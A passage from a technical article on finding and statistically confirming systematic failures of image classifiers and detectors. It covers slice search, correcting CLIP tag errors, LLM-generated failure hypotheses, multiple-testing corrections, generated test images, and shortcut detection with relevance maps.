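| Under an umbrella | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.70 |
| At night | 3,000 | 540 | 18% | 0.64 |
| Under an umbrella at night | 150 | 75 | 50% | 0.52 |
| In a wheelchair | 40 | 36 | 90% | −4.85 |

The wheelchair users score far below zero although the detector misses nearly all of them. Rearranging the formula shows that a slice can score above zero only if it contains more than (1 − α)/α of all the errors, which is one in 19 at α = 0.95. Here that means at least 53 misses, and the wheelchair users account for 36. Testing on ten times as many pedestrians would not help, because both the score and the 1% limit depend on the slice's share of the data. An evaluator should therefore list rare but dangerous conditions separately and look up their error rates directly, which is easy once every image has tags.

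SliceLine saves time by pruning, or skipping combinations that cannot reach the final list. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove images from it, so neither its size nor its number of errors can grow, although its error rate can. Suppose the detector misses 15 of 500 pedestrians in reflective vests. No combination that includes vests can contain more than 15 misses, so none can score above zero and SliceLine can skip them all. It also skips combinations that must be too small, and those whose best possible score is below the scores already on the list. It still returns the same list as an exhaustive search. On a table of 192 million rows, Sagadeeva and Boehm searched combinations of up to six conditions in about 42 minutes on a cluster of 13 machines.

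An earlier system, Slice Finder, tested whether each slice's errors were significantly higher than those on the rest of the data. The paper that introduced it, *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), warns that among many slices some will look bad by chance. Sagadeeva and Boehm left these tests out of SliceLine, arguing that false discoveries are unlikely when slices are large, the list is short and a person reviews it. Slice Finder also omitted a narrow slice if a broader one containing it already qualified. SliceLine does not, so its list can contain several versions of the same weakness.

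### Correcting for wrong tags

Gannamaneni and colleagues' Systematic Weakness Detector uses CLIP to produce the tags and SliceLine to search them. The search covers single tags and pairs of tags, and usually keeps only slices with an error rate at least 1.5 times the average.

Wrong tags tend to hide weaknesses. If a classifier fails on people in hats and CLIP tags many bareheaded people as wearing one, the slice "hat" fills up with images on which the classifier does well. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore estimate what the error rate would be with correct tags:

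true error = [e₁ · p₀ − e₀ · (1 − p₁)] / (p₁ + p₀ − 1)

For the attribute "hat", the terms are:

- e₁ is the classifier's error rate on images that CLIP tagged "hat".
- e₀ is its error rate on images that CLIP tagged "no hat".
- p₁ is the precision of the "hat" tag, the share of images tagged "hat" that really show one.
- p₀ is the precision of the "no hat" tag, the share of images tagged "no hat" that really show none.

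The formula comes from treating each tagged group as a mixture. Let a be the error rate on images that really show a hat, and b the error rate on the others. Then

e₁ = p₁ · a + (1 − p₁) · b

e₀ = (1 − p₀) · a + p₀ · b

and solving the two equations for a gives the correction. Suppose that 60% of the "hat" tags and 95% of the "no hat" tags are right, and that the observed error rates are 0.33 and 0.05. The true error on hats is then (0.33 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.4) / 0.55, or about 0.53. The classifier fails on more than half of the people in hats, although it fails on only a third of those with the tag.

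Subtracting the second equation from the first gives e₁ − e₀ = (p₁ + p₀ − 1) · (a − b). Wrong tags therefore multiply the gap between the two groups by the denominator, p₁ + p₀ − 1, which in this case shrinks it to 55% of its true size. If the denominator is zero, the two tagged groups contain the same share of hats, so the tag is useless and the detector discards the slice as invalid. If the denominator is only slightly above zero, the correction magnifies any random difference between the groups.

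To estimate the precisions, a person checks 60 images for each tag. In the example, a sample of that size gives the precision of 0.6 a standard error of about 0.06, which alone can move the corrected error anywhere between 0.49 and 0.59. For pairs of attributes, the detector multiplies the precisions of the single tags instead of having new samples checked.

The equations also assume independence, meaning that the classifier fails equally often on hats that CLIP recognised and hats that it missed, and equally often on bareheaded people whether CLIP tagged them correctly or not. This assumption is false when the same thing causes errors in both models. If CLIP tags headscarves as hats and the classifier also fails on them, the correction will attribute those failures to hats and overestimate the error. The full formula includes two more terms for these differences, but the detector omits them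 because estimating them takes too much manual work.

### The hats in the celebrity portraits

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is a good test of the correction because people have already tagged its images. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran the detector on all 202,599 portraits, using nine attributes, including age, beard, glasses and hat. The classifier was right on 94.44% of the portraits and did worst on people in hats. The table shows the detector's top seven slices, with the error rate according to CelebA's own tags in the last column.

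| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Hat, not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Hat, woman | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hat, young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hat, no glasses | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Hat, no goatee | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hat, not bald | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The observed error is too low in every row. The correction reduces the average distance from the true error from 0.16 to 0.10, but it overshoots in six of the seven rows. For hats without beards, the corrected error is as far above the true error as the observed error was below it. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is a reasonable basis for deciding what to examine next, but less so for dividing a budget between slices. Women in hats are the worst slice by the true tags, but the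 detector ranks them third.

CLIP's tags were poor for the slice of women in hats. CLIP put 7,393 portraits in this slice, but CelebA's tags list only 2,947, so at least 60% of them did not belong there. For "hat, not bald", the same calculation gives at least 37%. Mistakes about hats therefore seem to be more common in portraits of women, and multiplying the precisions of single tags cannot account for that. The correction did remove one false lead, "hat, pale skin", which was the top slice without it. The detector discarded that slice because CLIP's skin tags were too unreliable.

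A person still has to notice that the seven slices describe one weakness. A hat usually hides baldness, so "hat, not bald" is probably almost the same group as "hat". Even so, these descriptions are more useful than those from Domino, which put 64% of the failures into its top group and produced descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person".

The slice does not explain why hats cause failures. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest that the network treats the hat as the main object and therefore outputs "artifact". Another explanation is that "artifact" and "person" overlap in the label scheme. The network's other common wrong answer, "pompadour", supports this second explanation, because it is a hairstyle that the scheme lists at the same level as "person". Both explanations may be true, because the training labels could have taught the network to name the hat. An evaluator could test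 this by retraining only the last layer with both labels allowed. If the network then recognised the people in hats, its embedding must already have represented them, and the label scheme would be mainly at fault.

### From portraits to pedestrians

Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the detector to three networks for road and rail scenes. They cropped out each pedestrian so that CLIP would tag the person rather than the street. They also removed the smallest pedestrians because neither CLIP nor people could reliably judge their age or clothing. The results therefore do not cover people far away.

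| Network and images | Average error | Worst of the top five slices | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, street scenes (BDD100k) | 6% | Partly hidden, not blurry | 22% |
| SETR, street scenes (Cityscapes) | 1.5% | Adults with dark skin | 10% |
| Panoptic-FCN, railway scenes (RailSem19) | 64% | Young people with dark skin | 100% |

These would be serious weaknesses, but the figures are unreliable. All five top slices for Faster R-CNN include "not blurry", and it would be odd for a detector to have more trouble with sharp pictures. Only 48% of the "not blurry" tags and 71% of the "blurry" tags were right. The correction therefore divides by 0.19, which magnifies the gap between the two groups more than fivefold.

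Some of the corrected figures cannot be right. For SETR, they imply about 72 errors among 690 adults with dark skin, but only about 59 among all 997 people with dark skin, adults included. For the railway network, the listed distance from the average implies that the formula gave an error rate of 110%, which was evidently capped at 100% in the published table. The correction treats each slice separately, so its results may be inconsistent with each other. SliceLine's pruning would therefore be unsafe with corrected figures, because it relies on a slice never containing more errors than a larger slice that includes it. Gannamaneni and colleagues had few enough attributes to search every pair without pruning.

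The corrected list works best as a shortlist for manual tagging. The Cityscapes test covered about 7,500 pedestrians. At ten seconds per picture, one person could tag all of them for skin colour in about 21 hours, and then calculate the error rate without any correction.

### Letting a language model choose the attributes

An ODD may leave out conditions that matter to the model. *HiBug2*, also called *DebugAgent* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), has GPT-4 propose the attributes and tag the images. GPT-4 compares pairs of pictures from the dataset to find differences, and suggests properties that could make two classes hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the picture as a whole. One attribute was whether the picture contains a man-made object. BLIP, a vision-language model, mistook black bears for sloth bears when something like a zoo fence was visible, even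 though this attribute had seemed irrelevant to recognising bears.

The search skips slices with fewer than ten images, and for combinations of four attributes it was about 510 times as fast as an exhaustive search. Because this minimum is a fixed number rather than a share of the data, a larger test set brings rare conditions into the search. The disadvantage is that the search returns long lists. Chen and colleagues counted a slice as weak if the model scored at least 0.2 below its overall performance. With combinations of three attributes and only five classes of bear, they found 1,086 weak slices for ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. For the four detectors they tested on street scenes, the count ranged from 2,014 to 4,808. Some of these slices would appear by chance. A classifier that is right 78% of the time on every kind of picture would still score more than 20 points below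 that on about 5% of ten-image slices.

Many of the slices also share a cause, so the number of weak slices is a poor measure of how many things are wrong with a model. When Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 further on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 88%. Accuracy also rose from 84% to 86% on slices that shared a tag with that one, but fell from 83% to 79% on the others.

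Chen and colleagues do not correct for wrong tags, because a few misplaced images hardly change a slice's average. That is true if the mistakes are few. GPT-4 may well tag more accurately than CLIP, but its accuracy still needs checking, because wrong tags can make a slice's error look much lower than it is. For women in hats, the observed error was 0.38 when the true error was 0.69.

### GH-ESD: hypotheses in whole sentences

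Some failures are hard to express as a list of tags. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't show whether the person hides the bicycle or the bicycle hides the person. GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues at Apple first posted in December 2025, instead uses phrases such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Each phrase is a failure hypothesis. It states where the model does worse, and new images can confirm or refute it.

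A language model first writes hypotheses by listing situations that are likely to be difficult, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model then describes regions in a sample of the images, and the language model turns properties that recur in these descriptions into further hypotheses.

To match hypotheses with images, the method prompts a vision-language model with a yes-or-no question about whether the hypothesis fits each object the detector found, each object it missed and each false alarm. The matching score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. Prompting the model to output a number directly worked much less well.

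GH-ESD then tests whether errors become more common as the score rises. The steps are:

1. Keep only the objects with a score above 0.5.
2. Sort them by score and slide a window along the list, ignoring windows with too few objects, for example fewer than five.
3. In each window, fit a straight line that relates the error to the score.
4. Take the steepest upward slope from any window, and accept the hypothesis if it exceeds 0.2.

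For example, this rejected the hypothesis that the model does worse on very distant cars, because the error rate showed no consistent trend.

Taking the largest slope makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a hypothesis is irrelevant, and a detector fails on 10% of objects whatever their score. With 100 objects whose scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a single line fitted to all of them would exceed a slope of 0.2 by chance about 17% of the time. If the evaluator fits one line to the lower half and another to the upper half and keeps the larger slope, the probability rises to about 60%. Using more, shorter windows raises it further. A hypothesis can also pass because of one steep stretch, even if the error rate falls everywhere else.

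Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which requires a strong rank correlation between score and error that is statistically significant after a standard adjustment for testing many hypotheses at once. Its F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the largest slope. This suggests that false alarms were not a great problem in their experiment, but their benchmark makes false alarms less likely than they would be in practice.

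### The GESD benchmark

To build this benchmark, called GESD, Zhang and colleagues ran four detectors and a segmentation network on about 12,000 photographs of everyday objects, street scenes and faces. Three experienced researchers studied the failures and defined 42 hypotheses, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation (outlining objects exactly). Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching failures to these hypotheses and correcting the outlines. The smallest slice contains 12 open suitcases that the detectors missed, and the largest, for false stop signs, contains 2,449 red traffic signs.

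Outside these slices, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers. This makes scoring fair, since a method cannot lose points for finding a real weakness that the experts overlooked. But it also removes most of the scattered, unrelated errors that produce slopes by chance, which an ordinary test set would still contain.

The main measure, precision at 10, is the share of the ten best-matching images that belong to the experts' slice, averaged over the slices. The table gives the detection results, along with the same measure for the top 5 and top 20 images.

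| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

GH-ESD also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its hypotheses, so the last row is the fairest comparison. GH-ESD's advantage there is negligible for the top five images and grows further down the list. Results varied widely between slices. All ten images were right for red signs mistaken for stop signs, and six of ten were right for closed umbrellas that the detectors missed. Only two of ten were right for strollers mistaken for bicycles, because the closest hypothesis was "folding bicycle".

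Precision at 10 does not count superfluous hypotheses, so Zhang and colleagues also had Gemini judge whether each accepted hypothesis meant the same as one of the experts', although Gemini had written the hypotheses being judged. GH-ESD accepted 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched, and they covered 90% of the experts' slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched under a looser standard, and they covered 71%. GH-ESD's list is much easier to work through, but about a quarter of it was still wrong or irrelevant, even though the benchmark lacked most of the usual noise.

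In a repair experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector further on photographs of bicycles. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 28.6 with ordinary training, and to 33.6 when the training gave more weight to groups with high losses, including groups from pictures in which a person partly hides a bicycle. The second run also used an initial step size five times as large, so the weighting may not explain all of the extra improvement.

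### Failures that nobody named

A search along named conditions can find only conditions that a person or a model has named. In the celebrity portraits, for example, "pompadour" was one of the classifier's most common wrong answers, but baldness was the only hairstyle among the nine attributes. The search therefore could not have returned "people with pompadours", however often the classifier failed on them.

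Language models make the list of conditions longer but don't complete it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. GH-ESD succeeded mostly because of the language model's general knowledge of what is difficult. Hypotheses from that knowledge alone reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, while those drawn from the images reached 0.21. The method is therefore likely to work best on familiar difficulties, such as occlusion and blur, and worst on peculiarities of one dataset. For example, neither an ODD nor a language model is likely to list an image's compression settings, although networks can learn to rely on them.

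A condition may also be on the list but missing from the test set. Because conditions are named, an evaluator can write one down without having a picture of it and then collect some. Chen and colleagues generated new conditions automatically by replacing one tag in a known weak slice with a similar tag. On the new slices, a street-scene detector performed 64.6% worse than it did overall, but a bear classifier only 7.6% worse.

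Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest that clustering could complement their method, since it can find weaknesses outside the chosen attributes. An evaluator could search the named conditions first, set aside the failures that fall into confirmed weak slices, and cluster the rest. If the images in a cluster show pompadours, the evaluator can add hairstyle to the list of attributes, tag all the images and measure how often the model fails on each style.

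## Testing whether a group fails more often than chance

A search through many groups of images will find some with a high error rate even if the model's failures have nothing to do with what the images show. Before spending money on fixing the model's failures in one of these groups, an evaluator should calculate how likely an error rate that high would be by chance.

### Six errors in 40 images

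In an invented example, a classifier gets 5% of all test images wrong, but it gets 6 of the 40 images taken at dusk wrong. At the average rate it would make two errors on them. To find out how unusual six are, assume that dusk makes no difference, so that each image has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The probability of exactly k errors is then

P(k) = C(40, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(40 − k)

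where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 40. Adding up the probabilities for six or more errors gives about 0.014. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the slice is ordinary. It is not the chance that the slice is ordinary, which also depends on how common weak slices are. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

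If dusk was the only condition the evaluator looked at, 0.014 would be fairly good evidence. But a search over nine yes-or-no attributes and their pairs covers 18 single conditions and 144 combinations, or 162 slices. Real slices differ in size, but treating them all as sets of 40 images keeps the arithmetic simple:

| Errors in 40 images | Chance of at least this many in one ordinary slice | Expected number among 162 ordinary slices |
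|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.048 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.0034 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.0007 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Luck alone would produce about two slices as bad as "dusk". The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The new threshold is 0.00031, so a slice needs at least nine errors to be flagged. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also misses real weaknesses. A slice with a true error rate of 15%, three times the average, would reach nine errors only about 14% of the time.

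### Slices that share images

The calculation so far does not account for overlap, and slices from a search usually overlap a lot. "Hat, no beard" and "hat, not bald" contain many of the same portraits, so one unlucky batch of images makes both look bad. The expected number of false alarms is still about two, because expected values add whether or not the slices are independent. With 162 independent slices, the chance of at least one as bad as "dusk" is about 90%. With heavy overlap that chance is lower, but false alarms tend to come in groups. Five weak slices that share most of their images are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The Bonferroni correction remains valid, but it is stricter than necessary.

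An evaluator can account for the overlap by shuffling the errors. A program keeps the tags as they are, reassigns the errors to random images, and records the lowest p-value of any slice. Repeating this a thousand times shows how low that p-value tends to be when errors are unrelated to the tags. A slice in the original data stands out if its p-value is lower than the recorded value in at least 95% of the shuffles.

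Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a related method that gives a margin of error for every group at once. It uses the bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with some images repeated and others left out. The method measures how much each group's error rate changes, adjusts for group size, and records the largest change, then repeats this many times. The error rates of overlapping groups move together in every draw, so the margins reflect the overlap. Error rates vary more in small groups, so in one example the method widened the margins faster than usual for groups that made up less than 1% of the data.

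### Effect size and false discoveries

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. If a slice of 20,000 images has an error rate of 5.5% and the average is 5%, the p-value is below 0.001, but few developers would collect new data to fix a difference of half a percentage point. Conversely, a slice with two errors in ten images has four times the average error rate, but ten images drawn at random would include at least two errors about 9% of the time. An evaluator needs both the p-value and the effect size, which measures how large the difference is.

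Slice Finder, the system from *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, requires a slice to pass on both counts. It tests significance with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference in average loss between the slice and the rest of the data by the uncertainty of that difference. Its effect size is

√2 · (slice loss − loss on the rest) / √(slice variance + variance of the rest)

where the variances describe how much the loss differs from one example to another. A value of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. With more data the t-test becomes more sensitive, while the effect size stays about the same.

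The experiments used tables of census and credit card data rather than images, and they mostly required an effect size of at least 0.4. That would be a poor threshold for rare errors. If we count each error as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0, "dusk" has an effect size of 0.34, even though its error rate is three times the average. For classification errors, the gap in percentage points or the ratio of the two rates is easier to judge.

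Preventing every false alarm is often too strict for a list of slices that a person will review anyway. Analysts can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the slices on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.05/162, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It then accepts every slice up to the last one that meets its threshold. If the five lowest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.0008, 0.004 and 0.014, their thresholds are 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.0009, 0.0012 and 0.0015. The procedure then accepts three slices if none further down qualifies, while Bonferroni would accept only one. The standard guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, and a stricter version of the procedure allows any kind of overlap.

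The right guarantee depends on whether the goal is to flag groups or certify them. Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate when flagging groups on which a model may do badly. To certify that a model does well enough on a group, they use the stricter margins that hold for all groups at once, because wrongly certifying a group does more harm than wrongly flagging one.

Slice Finder could not easily use Benjamini–Hochberg because it generates slices as it goes, so the number of tests is not known in advance. It uses α-investing instead, which starts with an allowance of permitted error. Each test uses some of the allowance, and each discovery adds some back. Slice Finder tests slices with fewer conditions first and, among slices with the same number of conditions, larger ones first. It risks the whole allowance on every test, so by the usual rules of α-investing, one test that finds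 nothing leaves no allowance for later tests. This policy makes sense if the real weaknesses come early in the list, but small slices with several conditions come late, so a rare weakness may never be properly tested.

### The zebras that always fail

None of these corrections helps if a method used the errors to decide which images belong to a group. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of the images of zebras with people. A slice discovery method that looks for high error may return only the 10% that the model got wrong. Someone who sees this group may conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

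If there are 200 such images, the group contains 20 errors out of 20. The formula from the dusk example would give a p-value that stays significant after any Bonferroni correction, but the formula is valid only if the errors didn't influence which images are in the group. The true error rate across all 200 images is 10%. If the model's average error rate is also 10%, there is no weakness, and if the average is 2%, the weakness is real but much milder than the group's error rate implies.

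The remedy is to turn the group into a failure hypothesis, such as "the model does worse on zebras with people", and test it on new images that fit the description. Any image that fits belongs to the group, so the test also counts the 90% that the model gets right. Plumb and colleagues proposed evaluating people's hypotheses this way, and *Where Does My Model Underperform?* later did so.

Testing a description on the old images is not enough, because the worst slice in a search usually ranks worst partly by luck, and the old images still reflect that luck. With new images, the evaluator tests only one hypothesis and doesn't need to correct for 162 slices. Five errors in 40 new images are then enough for a p-value below 0.05, compared with nine in the original search.

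The test is only as reliable as the new sample. Whoever collects it should not see the model's answers and should fix the number of images beforehand, since a collector who keeps adding images until the result is significant will eventually get one by chance. Forty frames from one video are closer to one observation than to 40. Someone also has to check that the images fit the group's description. Zhang and colleagues point out that a group's high error rate may come from images that do not belong to the group, which is one reason GH-ESD looks for a trend instead.

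### How many images a rare condition needs

The number of images needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. The table gives the number of new images needed for about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when the average error rate is 5% and a single hypothesis is stated in advance.

| True error rate on the slice | New images | Errors needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 170 | 14 |
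| 15% | 52 | 6 |
| 20% | 27 | 4 |
| 30% | 14 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |

A severe weakness is therefore quick to confirm, even if the condition is rare. If the evaluator tests 162 hypotheses with a Bonferroni correction, confirming a weakness in a slice with an error rate of 15% takes more than twice as many images as the table lists.

One failure in five images is weak evidence of a systematic weakness, because an ordinary group with a 5% error rate would produce at least one about 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. Five successes are also weak evidence that a group is sound, since a model that fails on 45% of such images would still get all five right about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 images without a failure. The rule of three is a shortcut for such cases: after n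 images without a failure, the true error rate is probably below 3/n.

Significance depends on the number of images in a slice, not on its share of the dataset. The 36 misses among 40 wheelchair users, which SliceLine's score put at the bottom of the list, would be overwhelming evidence of a failure rate above chance in a test of that one condition. But many searches, such as the one in *AutoSlicer* (2022), set a minimum slice size and never test the slices below it.

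Random sampling is a slow way to find rare cases. If one pedestrian in 2,000 walks behind a low umbrella, collecting 27 examples would require sampling about 54,000 pedestrians. The alternatives are to search for matching photographs or to generate images.

### Searching for matching photographs

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures in which a vision-language model wrongly reports an object. They started with two sets of 50 queries for each of 380 objects. One set was phrases written by a language model, and the other was artificial images that an optimiser adjusted until the vision-language model reported the object and a separate object detector did not.

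For each query, the program retrieved the 20 real images with the most similar CLIP embeddings. It discarded those in which the detector found the object and, from the rest, kept those that misled the model. To check that an error was not isolated, it then retrieved 50 more images similar to each remaining one, excluding near-duplicates, and repeated the test. Across three models, this produced more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. In one cluster, PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, reported leopards in photographs of beads. The artificial queries led to failures far from anything the language model had suggested.

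When people checked 3,800 of the images, the object was actually present in 5.2% and the answer was unclear in 7.8%. These rates are low enough to use the images for finding hypotheses, but an evaluator should still check the labels before calculating an error rate.

The clusters have the same problem as the zebras, because they contain only images that misled the model. Fifty photographs of beads could be all the bead photographs the program tried or a small fraction of them. To get an error rate, an evaluator would have to retrieve new bead photographs and count both the model's correct answers and its errors.

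### PromptAttack and generated test images

For some conditions, even a web collection has too few photographs. In 2023, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues presented PromptAttack, which generates the test images from text (*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*). In their main experiment, they looked for minivans that ImageNet classifiers would mistake for other vehicles. They listed possible values for viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, and combined them into prompts such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest".

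The lists allowed 18,720 combinations. PromptAttack reduced these to 1,230 by combinatorial testing, which selects prompts so that every combination of values for any three of the five properties appears at least once. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, generated 16 images for each prompt. PromptAttack then ranked the prompts by the classifier's median confidence across the 16 images, because a median changes little when the generator gets a few images wrong.

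The small orange minivan in the snow was one of the prompts it found. VGG16, an older network, classified 25% of a larger set of 400 pictures as snowploughs, and a vision transformer did the same for 30% of 1,000. When the researchers changed only one property of a plain rear view, such as the colour or the weather, the transformer's rate was at most 3%, so a search through single conditions would have missed the weakness. Snowploughs are often orange and surrounded by snow, and their plough can't be seen from behind.

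Metzen and colleagues then found 16 matching photographs on the web. VGG16 mistook eight of them for snowplows, which supports the hypothesis. ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, mistook six of the photographs for snowplows but only 1% of the generated pictures. Sixteen hand-filtered photographs give only a rough estimate of the error rate, but a true rate of 1% would almost never produce six errors. Testing ConvNeXt-B only on generated pictures would therefore have missed what is probably a serious weakness on this slice.

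### Do generated images stand in for photographs?

Generated images can make a classifier's error rate look too high or too low. An image that does not show the requested object makes a correct prediction count as an error, while an unusually clear example makes a weak classifier look better than it is.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) filtered out pictures that showed the wrong object when they built *CNS-Bench*. They generated ImageNet objects in gradually heavier snow, fog and other conditions, and their filter compared each picture with its text and with the version without the condition. On pictures that people had labelled, it removed 88% of those that no longer showed the object and 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP's match between picture and text removed 36% of the good ones, including many hard cases, which made the classifier look more robust than it was.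 About 1% of the pictures in the final benchmark showed the wrong object.

Several results suggest that the remaining pictures are too easy. In the same study, a classifier trained on photographs was more accurate on generated bad weather than on real photographs of bad weather. Dünkel and colleagues think the photographs also suffered from noise and low quality, so the comparison may be unfair. But *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) also reports that classifiers had higher recall on hand-picked generated examples than on matched real ones. Generators that produce better-looking pictures have not solved this. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a network trained on pictures from the recent Qwen generator scored 98% on new Qwen pictures and 10% on photographs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older generator, the figures were 80% and 46%.

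Generators are also least reliable for rare cases, which evaluators most need them to produce. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that generators produce unrealistic pictures of rare driving conditions, probably because their training data included few realistic examples, and that they sometimes draw pedestrians that do not match the request.

Comparisons between conditions or models carry over from synthetic images to photographs better than error rates do. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), several generators recreated 10,400 ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats. A network could easily tell the copies from the originals, but models trained on the copies still tended to have higher error on photographs if they had higher error on generated pictures. In *RealityBench*, Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026)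 ranked 22 vision-language models on computer-rendered scenes of repair and installation work and on real photographs. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.63 for each of three questions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scenes were made with 3D software, which gives more control over the content than a text prompt does.

Weaknesses found on generated pictures can also guide the choice of new training images. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) used generated pictures to find the types of scene on which nine aerial detectors did worst, then added real images of those scenes to the training data. Eight of the nine detectors improved, by up to 13%. This supports the diagnosis only to the extent that the detectors improved more than they would have with the same number of other images.

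The most direct way to check whether models fail only because test images look artificial is to repeat part of the test on real images. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether driving models react to obstacles inserted into real street scenes. An ordinary detector found 99.3% of the visible obstacles, and the driving models that work from a single frame also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles. These results suggest that the models didn't ignore the inserted obstacles just because they looked artificial.

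*Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that pooling generated pictures with real photographs as if they were the same can bias the result. For ConvNeXt-B, adding the 400 generated minivans to the 16 photographs would have given an error rate of about 2%. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) describes tests that use synthetic data more cautiously to support a small real sample. In simulations, the tests detected real effects more often when the synthetic data were good, but had no advantage when the synthetic and real data pointed in opposite directions. An evaluator cannot know beforehand which case applies to a rare condition, so it is safer to use generated pictures to choose the hypothesis and photographs to estimate the error rate. If a model fails on half of the photographs, the first five may be enough to confirm the weakness.

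## Finding and confirming shortcuts

A test on new images can confirm that a detector misses more pedestrians under umbrellas, but not why. Those images may simply be blurred, rare in training or badly labelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of weaknesses that can arise from such causes without a misleading cue. A network that detected 98.1% of all hip fractures found only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of the less common cervical ones. Another network looked for abnormalities in X-rays of limbs and did worst on worn joints, probably in part because the dataset's labels marked only 60% of them as abnormal.

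A shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, may cause few or no errors on the test set, so an evaluator has to examine correct answers too. The evaluator first finds a cue that the model may be using, then shows that the model's answers depend on it.

### The horses with the copyright mark

An attribution map marks how much each region of a picture contributed to the model's decision. One way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Like the concept-based explanations described earlier, it divides the model's score for a class backwards among the network's units. If the score for "horse" is 10 and three units contributed 6, 3 and 1 to it, they receive those amounts as their relevance. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units below it in the same way:

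relevance of unit i = Σⱼ (contribution of i to j / all contributions to j) · relevance of unit j

The process ends at the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original score.

Reading thousands of such maps by hand takes too long. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

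1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class, including those the model got right.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link similar maps to each other and divide them into groups with few links between them. This is called spectral clustering.
4. Look at the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump between two neighbouring eigenvalues means that the groups are well separated.
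5. Have a person inspect the groups and decide which look suspicious.

The researchers applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One of their two models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small local patterns instead of using a deep network. SpRAy found four ways the classifier recognised horses. One group of maps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The remaining two highlighted a copyright mark near the bottom of the picture, one group for portrait pictures and the other for landscape. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a mark, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was created.

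The shortcut was hard to detect from the test scores. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5%, compared with 81.6% for a deep network that did not use the mark. In hindsight, the small gap was a clue, because the Fisher vector classifier was 12 points behind over all 20 classes.

The deep network also used a shortcut. To make the pictures square, the researchers had extended them by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a strip of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to use. People had missed this when they looked through maps from all 20 classes, but the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" showed unusually distinct groups. The network's output changed strongly when the researchers extended the pictures in a different way.

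SpRAy compares where the relevance lies in each picture, not what the picture shows there. This is probably why the copyright mark formed two groups, one for each picture format. A cue that appears in a different place in every picture might not form a group.

### Recurring patterns and stray marks

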